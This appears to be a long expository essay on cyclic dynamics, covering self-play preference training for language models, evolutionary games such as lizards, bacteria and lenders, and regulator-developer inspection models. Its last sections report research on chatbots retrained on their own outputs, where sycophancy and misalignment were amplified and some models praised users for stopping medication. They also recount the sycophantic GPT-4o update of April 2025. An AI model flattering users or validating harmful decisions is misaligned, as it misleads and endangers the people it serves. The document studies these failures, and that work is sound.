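Zhou and colleagues combine extragradient steps with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They prove that the latest version of the model, not only the average of all versions, converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. Each update multiplies their bound on the distance to that equilibrium by 1 − ηβ, where η is the step size and β is the strength of the penalty. Noise in the preference data leaves some error but does not slow convergence.

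The theorem requires a step size of at most 1/(β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible answers. With 1,000 possible answers and β = 0.1, halving the bound would take almost 14,000 updates, and a language model has far more possible answers. The theorem therefore shows that the method converges, but it cannot explain good results after a short training run.

Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, for ten passes through a set of questions about safety. Another copy of Gemma, fine-tuned on existing preference data, replaced human raters. For each method, they selected the two versions with the highest win rates against the starting model. The extragradient versions won 76.9% and 77.4% of these comparisons, against about 73% for Nash-MD and 70–72% for MPO. In direct comparisons with MPO, the extragradient method won only 51–53%. Selecting the best versions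 is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it doesn't show whether successive versions rotated.

In *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use optimistic steps, which treat the last round's win rates as a forecast of the next round's. They measure distance from equilibrium by the duality gap, which is zero at equilibrium. If a model's gap is 0.1, the strongest possible opponent beats it in 55% of comparisons. They prove that after T rounds the average model's gap is at most 4√D/T, where D depends on how far training might have to move the starting model. The previous bound shrank only in proportion to 1/√T.

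The gap cannot exceed 1, so the new bound is uninformative until T exceeds 4√D. For a model that starts with 100 equally likely answers, D can be as large as 4.6, in which case the bound becomes informative at the ninth round. The bound also covers only the average of all versions, whereas Zhang and colleagues release the last one, as is usual in practice.

The tests used a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral and an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3. The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and the scores are corrected for answer length. The Mistral model won 42.8% of comparisons, against 35.3% for the best competing method, and the Llama model won 48.6%, against 44.2%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, the Llama model did slightly worse than the best competing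 method, with 36.4% against 37.0%.

Many small steps away from the starting model can add up to a large move, so a penalty for leaving it can help even when each version stays close to the previous one. Zhang and colleagues argue that this closeness makes the penalty unnecessary, but Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, found that adding one to SPPO, an earlier self-play method without one, helped considerably. After three rounds of training, the penalty raised a Mistral model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.5% to 35.4%, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's from 38.8% to 43.7%, and Gemma-2B's from 50.5% to 51.8%. The penalty can also preserve variety. Over the three rounds, the Mistral model's answers to the same question became slightly more alike without the penalty and more varied with it.

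When Tang and colleagues continued SPPO for nine rounds, performance peaked at the third and then declined. They attribute the decline to over-optimisation, though it could look like the start of a cycle. The automatic judge that supplied the preferences had only 0.4 billion parameters, and it may have become unreliable as the answers moved away from those of the starting model.

A tournament between all saved versions could help distinguish the two explanations. If the versions are cycling, the judge used in training will itself rate some old versions above newer ones. If the model has learned to exploit the judge's errors, that judge will keep rating the newer versions higher while independent raters prefer the old ones. None of these studies reports such a tournament.

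Huang and colleagues handle circular preferences by changing the game during training. They give the score-based part of their preference model extra weight at first, then increase the weight of the circular part each round. With Gemma-2B as the preference model, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 43% with fixed weights to 44.75%. On Arena-Hard, the method reached 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for SPPO with ordinary scores. With the larger preference model, fixed weights did better on one benchmark in the second round. As with optimistic steps, the guarantee covers the average of all versions, not the latest one.

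The language-model results show that these corrections often improve scores. The results are weaker evidence that the corrections work by preventing rotation, because none of the experiments showed that the uncorrected models rotated. The models are also small by current standards, and most of the training runs were too short to reveal a slow cycle.

### From the laboratory to deployment

The mechanism needs only two sides with opposed interests, each reacting to the other's recent behaviour, so it can also operate between a deployed filter and real fraudsters. If it does, a bank should expect old attacks to return. Test cases from earlier years therefore remain useful, and a version of the filter that looks obsolete may become the best one again.

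The remedies are harder to transfer because a laboratory controls both players and can make them take a trial step, undo it and try again. A bank using extragradient steps would have to deploy a trial filter, wait for the fraudsters to respond and then withdraw it. Optimistic steps need only past observations, but they are much weaker if only one side uses them. With η = 0.1, one-sided use reduces the outward growth over 100 simultaneous steps from 64% to about 0.5%, but play does not turn inwards.

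Penalising only one side can work, as it did for the GAN discriminator. If only the filter is penalised for leaving the even split, simultaneous steps converge once the penalty's strength exceeds the step size. With η = 0.1 and a penalty of 0.2, the distance falls to about 0.6 after 100 steps. Even if the penalty pulls towards the wrong split, the filter still ends at the even split, because the fraudsters would otherwise keep moving. Only the fraudsters' split ends up off centre. This depends on the fraudsters following the gradient, which a bank cannot ensure.

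The bank also can't fully control timing. Customers may take weeks to report a fraud, so the filter often trains on old data. If the filter responds to the fraudsters' position one round later than in the simultaneous case, the distance grows to more than 2.5 times its initial value after 100 steps, instead of 1.64 times. Faster reporting could therefore improve stability more than a better learning algorithm would.

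The payoffs can also vary over time. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) study games whose payoffs vary periodically while the equilibrium stays the same. They prove that continuous-time play remains recurrent, but the average position may no longer converge to the equilibrium. For example, suppose fraud volume varies over a four-week period, and both sides adapt faster when there is more fraud, so that the two sides complete half of the circle in one busy week and the other half in three quiet weeks. They then spend three quarters of their time on the same side of the equilibrium, so their average position is about a third of the radius away from it.

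A bank that averaged its past filters would therefore get the wrong split, no matter how far back its records went. For two-player games with a finite number of strategies, Fiez and colleagues prove that each player's average payoff still converges to the average of its equilibrium payoffs. The bank's long-run catch rate could therefore match its equilibrium average even if its average filter was far from the equilibrium split. Recurrence can also fail if the payoffs change without a regular period or the equilibrium moves, as it might when a new payment method appears.

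Another advantage of laboratories is that developers can save both models and test today's model against every earlier opponent. A bank can only replay recorded attacks, which show whether its filter would catch last spring's fraud but not how the fraudsters would have responded to being caught.

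## Populations that play rock-paper-scissors, and inspectors who adapt

The previous example treated the bank as one player and the fraudsters as another. In reality, many fraudsters copy methods that work for others and drop those that fail, and many banks watch one another. Evolutionary game theory describes such a population by the share of its members that use each strategy. Successful strategies spread, but their success depends on how common each strategy is. The shares can therefore settle or cycle, as in a retraining loop.

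The standard rule of change is the replicator equation. Let xᵢ be the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ the average payoff of that strategy against the present population, and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄).

A strategy that earns 0.3 more than the average therefore grows at a rate of 30% per unit of time, while one that earns less than the average shrinks. A strategy that nobody uses stays unused. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) shows that imitation can produce this equation if individuals occasionally compare themselves with another random member of the population and, when that member earns more, copy its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

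### Winning, losing and the direction of the spiral

In rock-paper-scissors, the shares of the three moves rotate as they did for the three kinds of chatbot answer. When rock is common, paper spreads, then scissors, then rock again. Suppose a win adds to a player's score, a loss subtracts from it and a draw leaves it unchanged.

The product of the three shares shows whether this rotation grows or dies out. It has its maximum of 1/27 when all three strategies are equally common, and it is zero when any of them is missing. Its growth rate is the sum of the three strategies' growth rates, which comes to

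(gain − cost) × ½ [(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₁)²].

Because the squares are never negative, the product rises if a win adds more to the payoff than a loss subtracts, and the population spirals in towards equal shares. If the two amounts are equal, the product stays constant and the population circles forever. If a loss subtracts more, the population spirals out towards the extinction of one strategy after another. The table shows how one full turn changes a small deviation from equal shares.

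| Gain from a win | Cost of a loss | Size of the deviation after one turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 times the original |
| 1 | 1 | unchanged |
| 1 | 2 | 3.35 times the original |

As the population spirals outward, one strategy after another takes over almost completely, and each spell of dominance lasts longer than the one before. If a win adds 1 and a loss subtracts 2, each spell eventually lasts about twice as long as the last. Scissors shrinks at a rate of 2 while rock dominates but grows back at a rate of only 1 once paper takes over, so it takes twice as long to recover as it spent shrinking.

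Averaging over time also fails here, because the latest spell always takes up about half of all the time so far. The running average of each strategy's share keeps swinging between roughly 14% and 57% and never settles at one third. Hofbauer and Sigmund give this as an example of time averages that don't converge. The averages that worked for the circling bank and fraudsters would be misleading here, however long the record.

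In a finite population, a strategy whose share falls to one in a million soon dies out. If scissors disappears, paper beats rock and the cycle ends with paper alone. Chance can cause this even when the gain from winning equals the loss from losing. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) shows that random fluctuations push a finite population outwards from one closed circle to the next.

### Three kinds of lizard

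Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different way of finding mates. Orange males are aggressive and take over large territories from blue males. Yellow males resemble females and sneak onto those large territories to mate. Blue males defend small territories and guard their females, which keeps yellow males out.

*An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) uses a study of these lizards as an opening example. The biologists Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively followed the lizards, which mature in one year, along 250 metres of sandstone in California from 1990 to 1995. From 1991 on, they mapped the home ranges of 62 to 127 males and 106 to 189 females a year, and estimated each male's success from the females on his range. Blue males were common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995.

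One turn of a cycle is weak evidence, since weather or chance could also produce it. The effects of neighbours are stronger evidence because they show directly which type gains from which. In 1992, each orange neighbour reduced a blue male's exclusive access by 0.11 females and increased a yellow male's by 0.23. Blue males gained a share of 0.25 females for each yellow neighbour. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* notes that the oscillation looks slightly damped and that the model built from these data matches it only qualitatively. However, *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, which uses a continuous record from 1990 to 2013 and three experimental populations, confirms that each type beats one rival and loses to the other.

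Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found that the three types come from two versions of one gene, not three as researchers had long assumed. All 44 orange males they examined carried two copies of one version, while most blue and yellow males carried at least one copy of the other. They propose that a male with this second version turns blue if he wins a territory and yellow if he doesn't. In 14 years of surveys, blue and yellow males tended to be common in the same years, and orange males in the others. An even three-way rotation would make every pair of types negatively correlated.

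This flexibility affects whether the population cycles. The old three-version model predicted cycles of 44 generations, whereas the lizards cycle in about five years. One version of the new model has a cycle of six generations, but others settle at a steady mix. Flexibility also makes the population less likely to lose a gene version. In simulations of 100 lizards over 1,000 generations, the old model lost one in 91% of runs. The new model lost one in only 3% of runs when 40% of the males that could turn either colour became yellow, and never when the lizards adjusted that proportion to the number of orange males. A population can keep several strategies without long swings if some of its members can change strategy within their lifetime.

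### Three strains of bacteria

Researchers can study a rock-paper-scissors cycle under controlled conditions using three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One strain produces a toxin that kills a sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows a third strain, whose resistance to the toxin slows its growth. The resistant strain in turn outgrows the producer, because making the toxin slows the producer's growth even more. In liquid, the resistant strain grew at 59% of the sensitive strain's rate and 1.9 times the producer's.

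In 2002, biologists at Stanford and Yale grew all three strains together in three environments. In the first, they shook the bacteria in flasks and moved a sample to fresh liquid every day. In the second, they grew the bacteria on plates. Each day they pressed the plate onto velvet, then pressed a fresh plate onto the velvet to copy the spatial pattern. The third was the same except that they pressed the old plate onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern. Each treatment had three repeats and lasted a week, or about 66 generations.

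All three strains survived at high numbers on the undisturbed plates. In the flasks and on the scrambled plates, the toxin producer drove the sensitive strain below detectable levels, and the resistant strain then displaced the producer. The scrambled plates had the same surface as the undisturbed ones, which shows that mixing caused the losses. The review *Spatial structure* explains that on a surface, the cycle runs separately in many places, so no strain can win everywhere at once. Patches of producers spread into sensitive bacteria while resistant patches spread into producers. Counting only each plate's totals would have shown three thriving strains but missed the continual turnover at any one spot.

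The biologists stopped the experiment after a week because new resistant mutants had begun to arise from the sensitive strain, which changes how the strains compete. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the three strains could coexist indefinitely.

### Lenders that adjust and applicants who fake

The replicator equation can also describe lenders and loan applicants. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models a large population of lenders, each using either a moderate or a strict cut-off. Some applicants are creditworthy and choose whether to pay 5 to improve their application further. The others are not, and can either fake their data at a cost of 1 or become creditworthy at a cost of 5. A loan is worth 50 to an applicant, and a lender loses 50 on a loan that goes bad.

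In the basic version, moderate lenders can't recognise fakes. Strict lenders reject them, but they also reject creditworthy applicants who haven't improved their application and uncreditworthy ones who have genuinely improved. Uncreditworthy applicants therefore gain nothing by improving honestly instead of faking, and they all end up faking.

Suppose that 85% of applicants are creditworthy and that a repaid loan earns the lender 20. The population can settle in either of two states. In one, all lenders are strict, all creditworthy applicants pay for the extra improvement, and lenders earn 0.85 × 20 = 17 per applicant. In the other, all lenders are moderate and creditworthy applicants skip the extra improvement, but lenders lose 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 per applicant to fakers, which leaves them 9.5. A lender can't escape the second state by becoming strict alone, because it would reject every creditworthy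 applicant as well as every faker.

Couto and colleagues then varied how quickly lenders adjust compared with applicants, which they interpret as the speed of retraining. This speed multiplies only the lenders' equation, so it doesn't move the two end states or change their stability, but it affects which one the population reaches. From 8,000 evenly spaced starting points, 30% of the runs ended in the moderate state when both sides adjusted at the same speed, and 52% when lenders were five times as fast. Faster retraining therefore led more often to the state lenders like least.

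The payoffs explain why the outcome depends on how fast lenders adapt. Creditworthy applicants keep shifting towards improving their applications until more than 90% of lenders are moderate, and this shift makes strictness profitable. If all other applicants are faking, moderation is profitable as long as more than 44% of creditworthy applicants submit unimproved applications. Fast lenders can all become moderate before applicants have changed much, and the moderate state then sustains itself. Slow lenders are still divided when most applicants have improved, so they become strict.

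This result may depend on competition between lenders. Couto and colleagues contrast it with an earlier model by Zrnic and colleagues, in which a single decision-maker faces the applicants and faster updating lowers both sides' losses. Lenders in the population model also copy whichever cut-off earns more instead of fitting a model to data. So the result is a general warning about speed, and an actual lender can't use it to decide how often to retrain.

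### When cycling is better than settling

Unlike in these two end states, cycles appear when strict lenders offer recourse, which means they tell rejected applicants what to change and accept those who genuinely change it. Suppose now that half of all applicants are creditworthy and a repaid loan earns 10. When nearly all lenders are moderate, faking is the easiest way to get a loan, so it spreads. Lenders then lose money and become stricter, and applicants respond by improving honestly. But strict lenders turn away creditworthy applicants who see no reason to improve, so lenders relax again.

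At the centre of the cycle, applicants gain as much from faking as from improving, and moderate lenders earn as much as strict ones. An applicant who improves always gets the loan and gains 50 − 5 = 45. One who fakes gains 50m − 1, where m is the share of lenders who are moderate, so the two gains are equal when m is 92%. A moderate lender earns 0.5 × 10 = 5 per applicant from creditworthy people whom a strict lender would reject, and loses 0.5 × 50f = 25f, where f is the share of the other applicants who fake. These amounts are equal when f is 20%. Over a full cycle, m and f average these values.

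An average of 20% is better than in the basic version, where everyone who isn't creditworthy fakes. In the cycle, creditworthy applicants also don't have to improve further. A regulator who treated every oscillation as a fault might therefore suppress the better outcome.

The cycle arises only if many lenders are moderate and many applicants are honest at the start. If every strategy starts with an equal share, the population instead settles into a state where about 65% of lenders are strict, every creditworthy applicant bears needless expense, and the other applicants improve honestly. If more than 83% of applicants are creditworthy, the population no longer cycles, and lenders are moderate while faking is universal. Better detection works more reliably than recourse. When moderate lenders can recognise every fake, 96% of starting points lead to a state where lenders are moderate, applicants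 improve honestly and there is no needless expense, although Couto and colleagues call perfect detection unrealistic.

### A regulator and the developers it inspects

Inspectors and the people they inspect can form a similar loop. Suppose an AI developer gains 1 by cutting corners on safety but pays a fine of 5 if an inspector catches it. The regulator spends 1 on each inspection and gains 10 from each violation it catches. Let x be the share of developers that cut corners and y the share that inspectors check.

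If inspectors check a share y of developers, cutting corners brings an average payoff of 1 − 5y, which is zero when y is 20%. If a share x of developers violate the rules, an inspection brings an average payoff of 10x − 1, which is zero when x is 10%. Neither side gains by changing its behaviour when inspectors check 20% of developers and 10% of developers violate the rules.

If many developers and many inspectors copy their more successful peers at equal speeds, the replicator equation becomes

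dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 5y), dy/dt = y(1 − y)(10x − 1).

When more than 10% of developers violate the rules, inspections are worth their cost and become more common. Once inspectors check more than 20% of developers, violations decline. When violations fall below 10%, inspections are no longer worth their cost, so they become rarer and violations eventually rise again. If x is the share of developers violating the rules and y is the share inspected, x(1 − x)⁹ y(1 − y)⁴ stays constant, which keeps the two shares on a closed curve around the balance point. For example, if 30% of developers violate the rules and inspectors check 20% of them, violations later fall to 1.4% before rising to 30% again, while inspections range from 3% to 53%. A single evaluation of the industry could therefore find almost perfect compliance or widespread violations, depending on when in the cycle it takes place.

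As in the game between the bank and the fraudsters, the average over a full cycle equals the balance point, so violations average exactly 10%. This average comes from the inspectors' equation, which doesn't include the size of the fine. A higher fine therefore reduces inspections but leaves average violations unchanged, and it can make the swings wider. Both cases in the table start with 30% of developers violating and 20% under inspection.

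| Fine | Average share inspected | Average share violating | Range of violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 1.4% to 30% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 0.2% to 46% |

To reduce the average violation rate, a government would have to make inspections cheaper or increase the reward for catching a violation. If that reward were 20 instead of 10, the average rate would fall to 5%.

### Whether the cycle would last

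In a finite population, chance eventually ends this cycle too. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copied one another, running each setting 100,000 times. Very high penalties nearly always eliminated crime, because they made the cycle pass so close to zero crime that chance could remove the last offenders. Penalties barely above the gain from crime also worked, because they drove nearly all inspectors to inspect, while intermediate penalties worked less well than either.

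With extremely few inspectors, the outcome depended mainly on the starting point. In the example with developers, the dividing line would be 10% violating. If more than that violated at the start, inspectors would probably all start inspecting, and violations would disappear. If only 5% did, inspectors would probably all stop, and violations would take over.

These results restore the deterrent effect of high fines, but they assume that people only imitate others. Once the last offender is gone, nobody is left to copy, so crime can never return. A developer, though, can think of cutting corners without seeing a rival do it. Even rare experiments would let violations reappear and could restart the cycle.

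The exact circling also depends on how individuals copy one another. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain that when two populations follow the replicator equation, no mixed equilibrium can attract nearby states, for the same reason that volume-preserving play between two models keeps returning. But if individuals compare themselves with two or more others before copying, the equilibrium in a game like this one becomes stable. Nobody knows which of these rules developers and inspectors follow more closely.

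A regulator that acts as one organisation could stop the cycle by committing to a fixed inspection rate. If it always checked 21% of developers, the average payoff from cutting corners would be 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, and violations would fade out. The inspections would cost the regulator 0.21 per developer and eventually catch nobody. A government that judged the regulator by the number of violations it caught would consider the inspections wasteful and might cut its budget, which would start the cycle again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) likewise models a large population facing a single inspector, which describes most national regulators better than a crowd of inspectors.

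An inspection may also miss violations. If each inspection has only a 50% chance of detecting a violation, inspectors must check 40% of developers to make violations unprofitable, and the balance share of violations rises to 20%.

Local interaction can keep such cycles going, as it did for the bacteria. *Understanding recurrent crime as system-immanent collective behavior* (2013) models criminals, ordinary people and inspectors who punish crime, all interacting with their neighbours. When inspecting is a small burden and crime brings only a small gain, criminals beat ordinary people, ordinary people beat inspectors because they avoid the burden of inspecting, and inspectors beat criminals. Outbreaks of crime then recur, while under other conditions one group takes over.

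### Users, developers and regulators

Recent models of AI regulation also include users. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), users decide whether to trust a system, developers whether to make it safe, and regulators whether to enforce the rules. The model produces safe systems and trust only if regulators have a reason to enforce the rules. One solution is for governments to reward regulators that do a good job, which leads to some safe development and some trust if the system isn't too risky for users.

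This solution can recreate the inspection loop. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), in which language-model agents play the three roles, describes strict regulators as bearing a cost and benefiting when they catch an unsafe developer. If every developer complied, strict regulators would bear the cost without catching anyone, so leniency would spread and full compliance couldn't last under this reward alone. Partial compliance can't attract nearby states either, because Hofbauer and Sigmund's result also holds for three populations. A lasting mixture of safe and unsafe developers would have to circle or drift under the replicator equation.

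Another solution in *Trust AI Regulation?* lets users base their trust on how effective regulators are. This leads to effective regulation and safe systems if enforcement isn't too expensive. It could also stop the cycle, because a lenient regulator would lose users' trust even when there were no violations to catch. But users would need accurate information about regulators, and *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* assumes that a regulator's reputation is public before the game starts. If checking that reputation took effort, users would have little reason to check while all regulators were strict, and leniency could spread unnoticed.

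Other models give the task of checking developers to someone other than the regulator. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), regulators don't adapt, and enforcement only sets the developers' payoffs. Users meet the same developers repeatedly and choose when to adopt a system and how often to monitor it. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), journalists investigate developers and advise users. Cycles could still arise without an adaptive regulator. If monitoring takes time or money, users have less reason to monitor when nearly all systems are safe, which gives developers more reason to cut corners.

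Researchers often use such models to find stable end states. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), for example, looks for stable combinations of strategies among regulators, users and companies whose systems can generate true or false information. The lending model shows why knowing the stable states is not enough to predict a policy's outcome. Two policies can have the same stable states but lead the same industry to different ones because their speeds of adjustment differ.

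The equations also assume populations large enough for shares to change smoothly, but only a few companies develop the most capable AI systems. With five developers, a single violator makes up 20% of the industry, twice the balance share in the example. Such an industry couldn't follow the smooth curve, and might instead go through irregular periods of calm, scandal and stricter enforcement. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists how scandals and highly publicised failures affect developers' incentives among the open questions for researchers.

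## Chatbots retrained on their own outputs and on users' reactions

Some of the text a chatbot writes ends up in the training data for later models, and its users' ratings help developers decide which answers to reward. Training on this text mostly makes the next version resemble the last one. Ratings can strengthen or weaken a trait, because users may want more of it or may have had enough of it. Alternation is therefore much more likely to come from users' reactions than from copying, but the experiments so far have not included users who turn against a trait.

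### Mixing human and generated text

The first worry about this loop was model collapse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models degrade when developers repeatedly train them on generated data. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies that found keeping real data in the training mixture can prevent this.

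If a constant share λ of the training text is generated, the model's distance from the human distribution is multiplied by λ each round. Hardt also proves that the model still converges to the human distribution when the share of fresh human text declines over time, as long as the sum of those shares over all rounds grows without limit. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it does, and only 1% of the initial error is left after 99 rounds. Shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to just 1, and 29% of the error never goes away.

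Many developers keep their old data, which slows convergence because that data contains the errors of earlier models. Suppose a pool starts with one round's worth of data, and each round adds equal amounts of human and generated text. After 100 rounds, about 11% of the initial error remains. A developer who trained only on the latest half-and-half mixture would have less error than that after four rounds, at least with unlimited data.

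None of these mixtures can make the versions alternate if the fresh text doesn't depend on the model. But people might change how they write to avoid sounding like a chatbot. If their writing moves c units away from the model's style for every unit by which the model departs from the human norm, the feedback coefficient is b = λ − (1 − λ)c. The swings grow when b is below −1, which with equal parts of human and generated text requires c to be above 3. The threshold is this high because the generated text keeps the next model close to the current one.

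### Seven traits over many generations

Roe and colleagues tested whether a trait grows when a model learns from its own outputs. They gave a model the trait by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples, then trained each new version on text from the previous one. The seven traits were:

- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone
- superstitious optimism
- hopelessness
- sycophancy, or flattering agreement
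- misanthropy
- pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia
- misalignment, which they produced with examples of risky financial advice

GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, scored the answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplifying the trait if any version from the fourth retraining onwards scored at least 15 points higher than the model that first received the trait.

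In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Each version normally started again from the original model, so only the generated answers could pass the trait on. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed roughly constant, and in some settings it lasted for at least 20 rounds. Traits grew stronger in a few runs with very little data. Optimism grew when the researchers used 24 examples to create it and 30 or 40 answers in each later round, but with 26 examples it almost disappeared by the sixth round.

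Roe and colleagues then repeated the amplifying runs with different random numbers. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 runs when they reused the model that had first received the trait, but in only 1 of 170 when they retrained that model too. The second figure makes amplification look more fragile than it is, because many of the retrained models hardly had the trait to begin with. For some traits, two extra examples were enough to turn a faint trait into a strong one. When they reused the first model, hopelessness grew again in 36 of 60 runs.

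The second method used free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate training on web text at a small scale. Across three traits and four models, only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait, and in the clearest cases the effect disappeared when the number of documents per round rose from 30 to 50.

The third method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to give the preferred one. Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, as if users always preferred the newest style. When each round of training started from the previous version, optimism and bliss grew reliably across many settings, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. When each round started from the original model, the traits mostly stayed at the same level. In the one exception, the scores stopped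 rising after the second round.

Suppose one round of preference training always raises a trait by 5 points and the original model scores 20. Versions that each continue from the last score 25, 30, 35 and so on, while versions that restart from the original model score 25 every time. But Roe and colleagues found no significant amplification when they kept training one model on its own documents without restarting. The trait grew reliably only when training both continued from the last version and rewarded being different from an earlier one.

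Amplification often damaged the model. One optimistic model eventually answered almost entirely in emojis, which any developer would notice. Continued preference training left the answers fairly coherent, although the sentences became very short. Some sycophantic models also stayed fluent while praising users for dangerous decisions, such as stopping their medication. Roe and colleagues therefore advise developers to track traits that users are likely to reward and to limit how many rounds of preference training build on each other.

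These results don't rule out cycles. The simulated preferences always favoured the newest model, but Roe and colleagues acknowledge that real users may stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme. Their definition of amplification also doesn't separate a trait that rises from one that swings up and down. A run whose scores alternated between 40 and 60 would count as amplification if it began at 40 but not if it began at 60. The datasets were also small, and every conversation was a single question and answer.

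### Users whose tastes follow the model

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users change along with the model. In each round, the model generates candidates, users pick the ones they like, and the developer trains the next version on those picks, possibly mixed with a fixed set of reference data. If users choose from many candidates, the share of each kind of output follows

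new share = (1 − λ) × reference share + λ × old share × exp(τr) / average of exp(τr).

Here r measures how well that kind of output matches users' current preferences, τ is how selective users are, and λ is the share of generated data. After each retraining, users' preferences move a fraction β of the way towards the new model's average output.

Without reference data, an output that users like slightly more than the others becomes more common every round, and users' preferences shift further towards it as it spreads. Wei and colleagues prove that any single kind of output can take over completely if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model and users' preferences, provided that no other kind has the same features. In their main experiment, an image generator made ten kinds of pictures, and about 10% were aeroplanes at the start. The share of aeroplanes rose above 95% within 20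 rounds when users initially preferred them, but cats took over when users initially preferred cats. Sports news likewise grew to over 90% of the output of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, within ten rounds.

Reference data removed this dependence on the starting point. When 90% of each training set was an even mixture of real pictures, the model's output stayed close to even whether users had first preferred aeroplanes or cats. When reference data made up half of each training set, aeroplanes levelled off at around 50% of the output.

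Wei and colleagues prove that there is exactly one stable outcome if λ is small enough, but their condition is far too strict to help a developer decide how much reference data to use. At the selectivity in the experiments, τ = 5, the theorem would require generated data to make up less than one ten-billionth of the training set. Even if users picked at random, it would require more than five sixths of the training set to be reference data, although any fixed amount of reference data would be enough in that case.

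The choice of reference data can matter more than the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the pictures. An even mixture of reference data missed this target when it supplied half of the training data, but a mixture almost entirely of those four kinds met it while supplying only a third.

In this model, users always come to like what they see, so their reactions reinforce the trend. The alternative response rules that Wei and colleagues discuss also move preferences towards the model, but at different speeds. The result changes if users tire of what they see and their preferences move away from the model's average output. With two unrelated styles that are almost equally common, no reference data, and the main experiment's values of τ = 5 and β = 0.01, the balance between the styles then swings back and forth about once every 40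 retrainings. The swings take about 140 retrainings to shrink by half. An experiment of 20 rounds would cover only half a cycle and could easily look like a lasting trend. If half of the training data were a fixed, even mixture of the two styles, the balance would settle without swinging.

Irregular movement isn't good evidence of such a cycle either. The shares of news topics in the GPT-2 experiments went up and down between rounds, which Wei and colleagues attribute to unstable training on small datasets. As with the retrained trading algorithms, a developer would have to repeat the runs to tell a cycle from noise.

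### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of users' reactions changing a deployed chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such updates in two steps after the initial training on large amounts of text. The model first learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning then makes highly rated answers more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, which had each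 looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

Before release, automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update, trusting the positive results. Days later, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The user trial was a snapshot evaluation, which could show whether people liked the model's answers at first but not whether they would still like them after prolonged use.

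By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The episode began as an ordinary step in a retraining loop, since the ratings of deployed models helped to train the next one. Staff noticed the problem and corrected it by bringing back an old version, not by retraining. The case also shows a limit of restarting each update from a pre-trained model, which OpenAI's description suggests it does. In the experiments by Roe and colleagues, restarting usually prevented a trait from building up over many rounds, but in April a badly weighted reward apparently produced too much of the trait in a single round.

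### From too flattering to too cold

In August 2025, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default and removed older ones from the menu. Many users found GPT-5 distant. ITdaily's *GPT-5 Gets a Warmer Personality and Fewer Restrictions* reports that the company then gave paying users access to GPT-4o again. It also made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier based on feedback that it felt too formal", according to the announcement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. This change also drew complaints. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the model now used phrases such as "good question" more often, although OpenAI found no increase in flattery in its internal tests.

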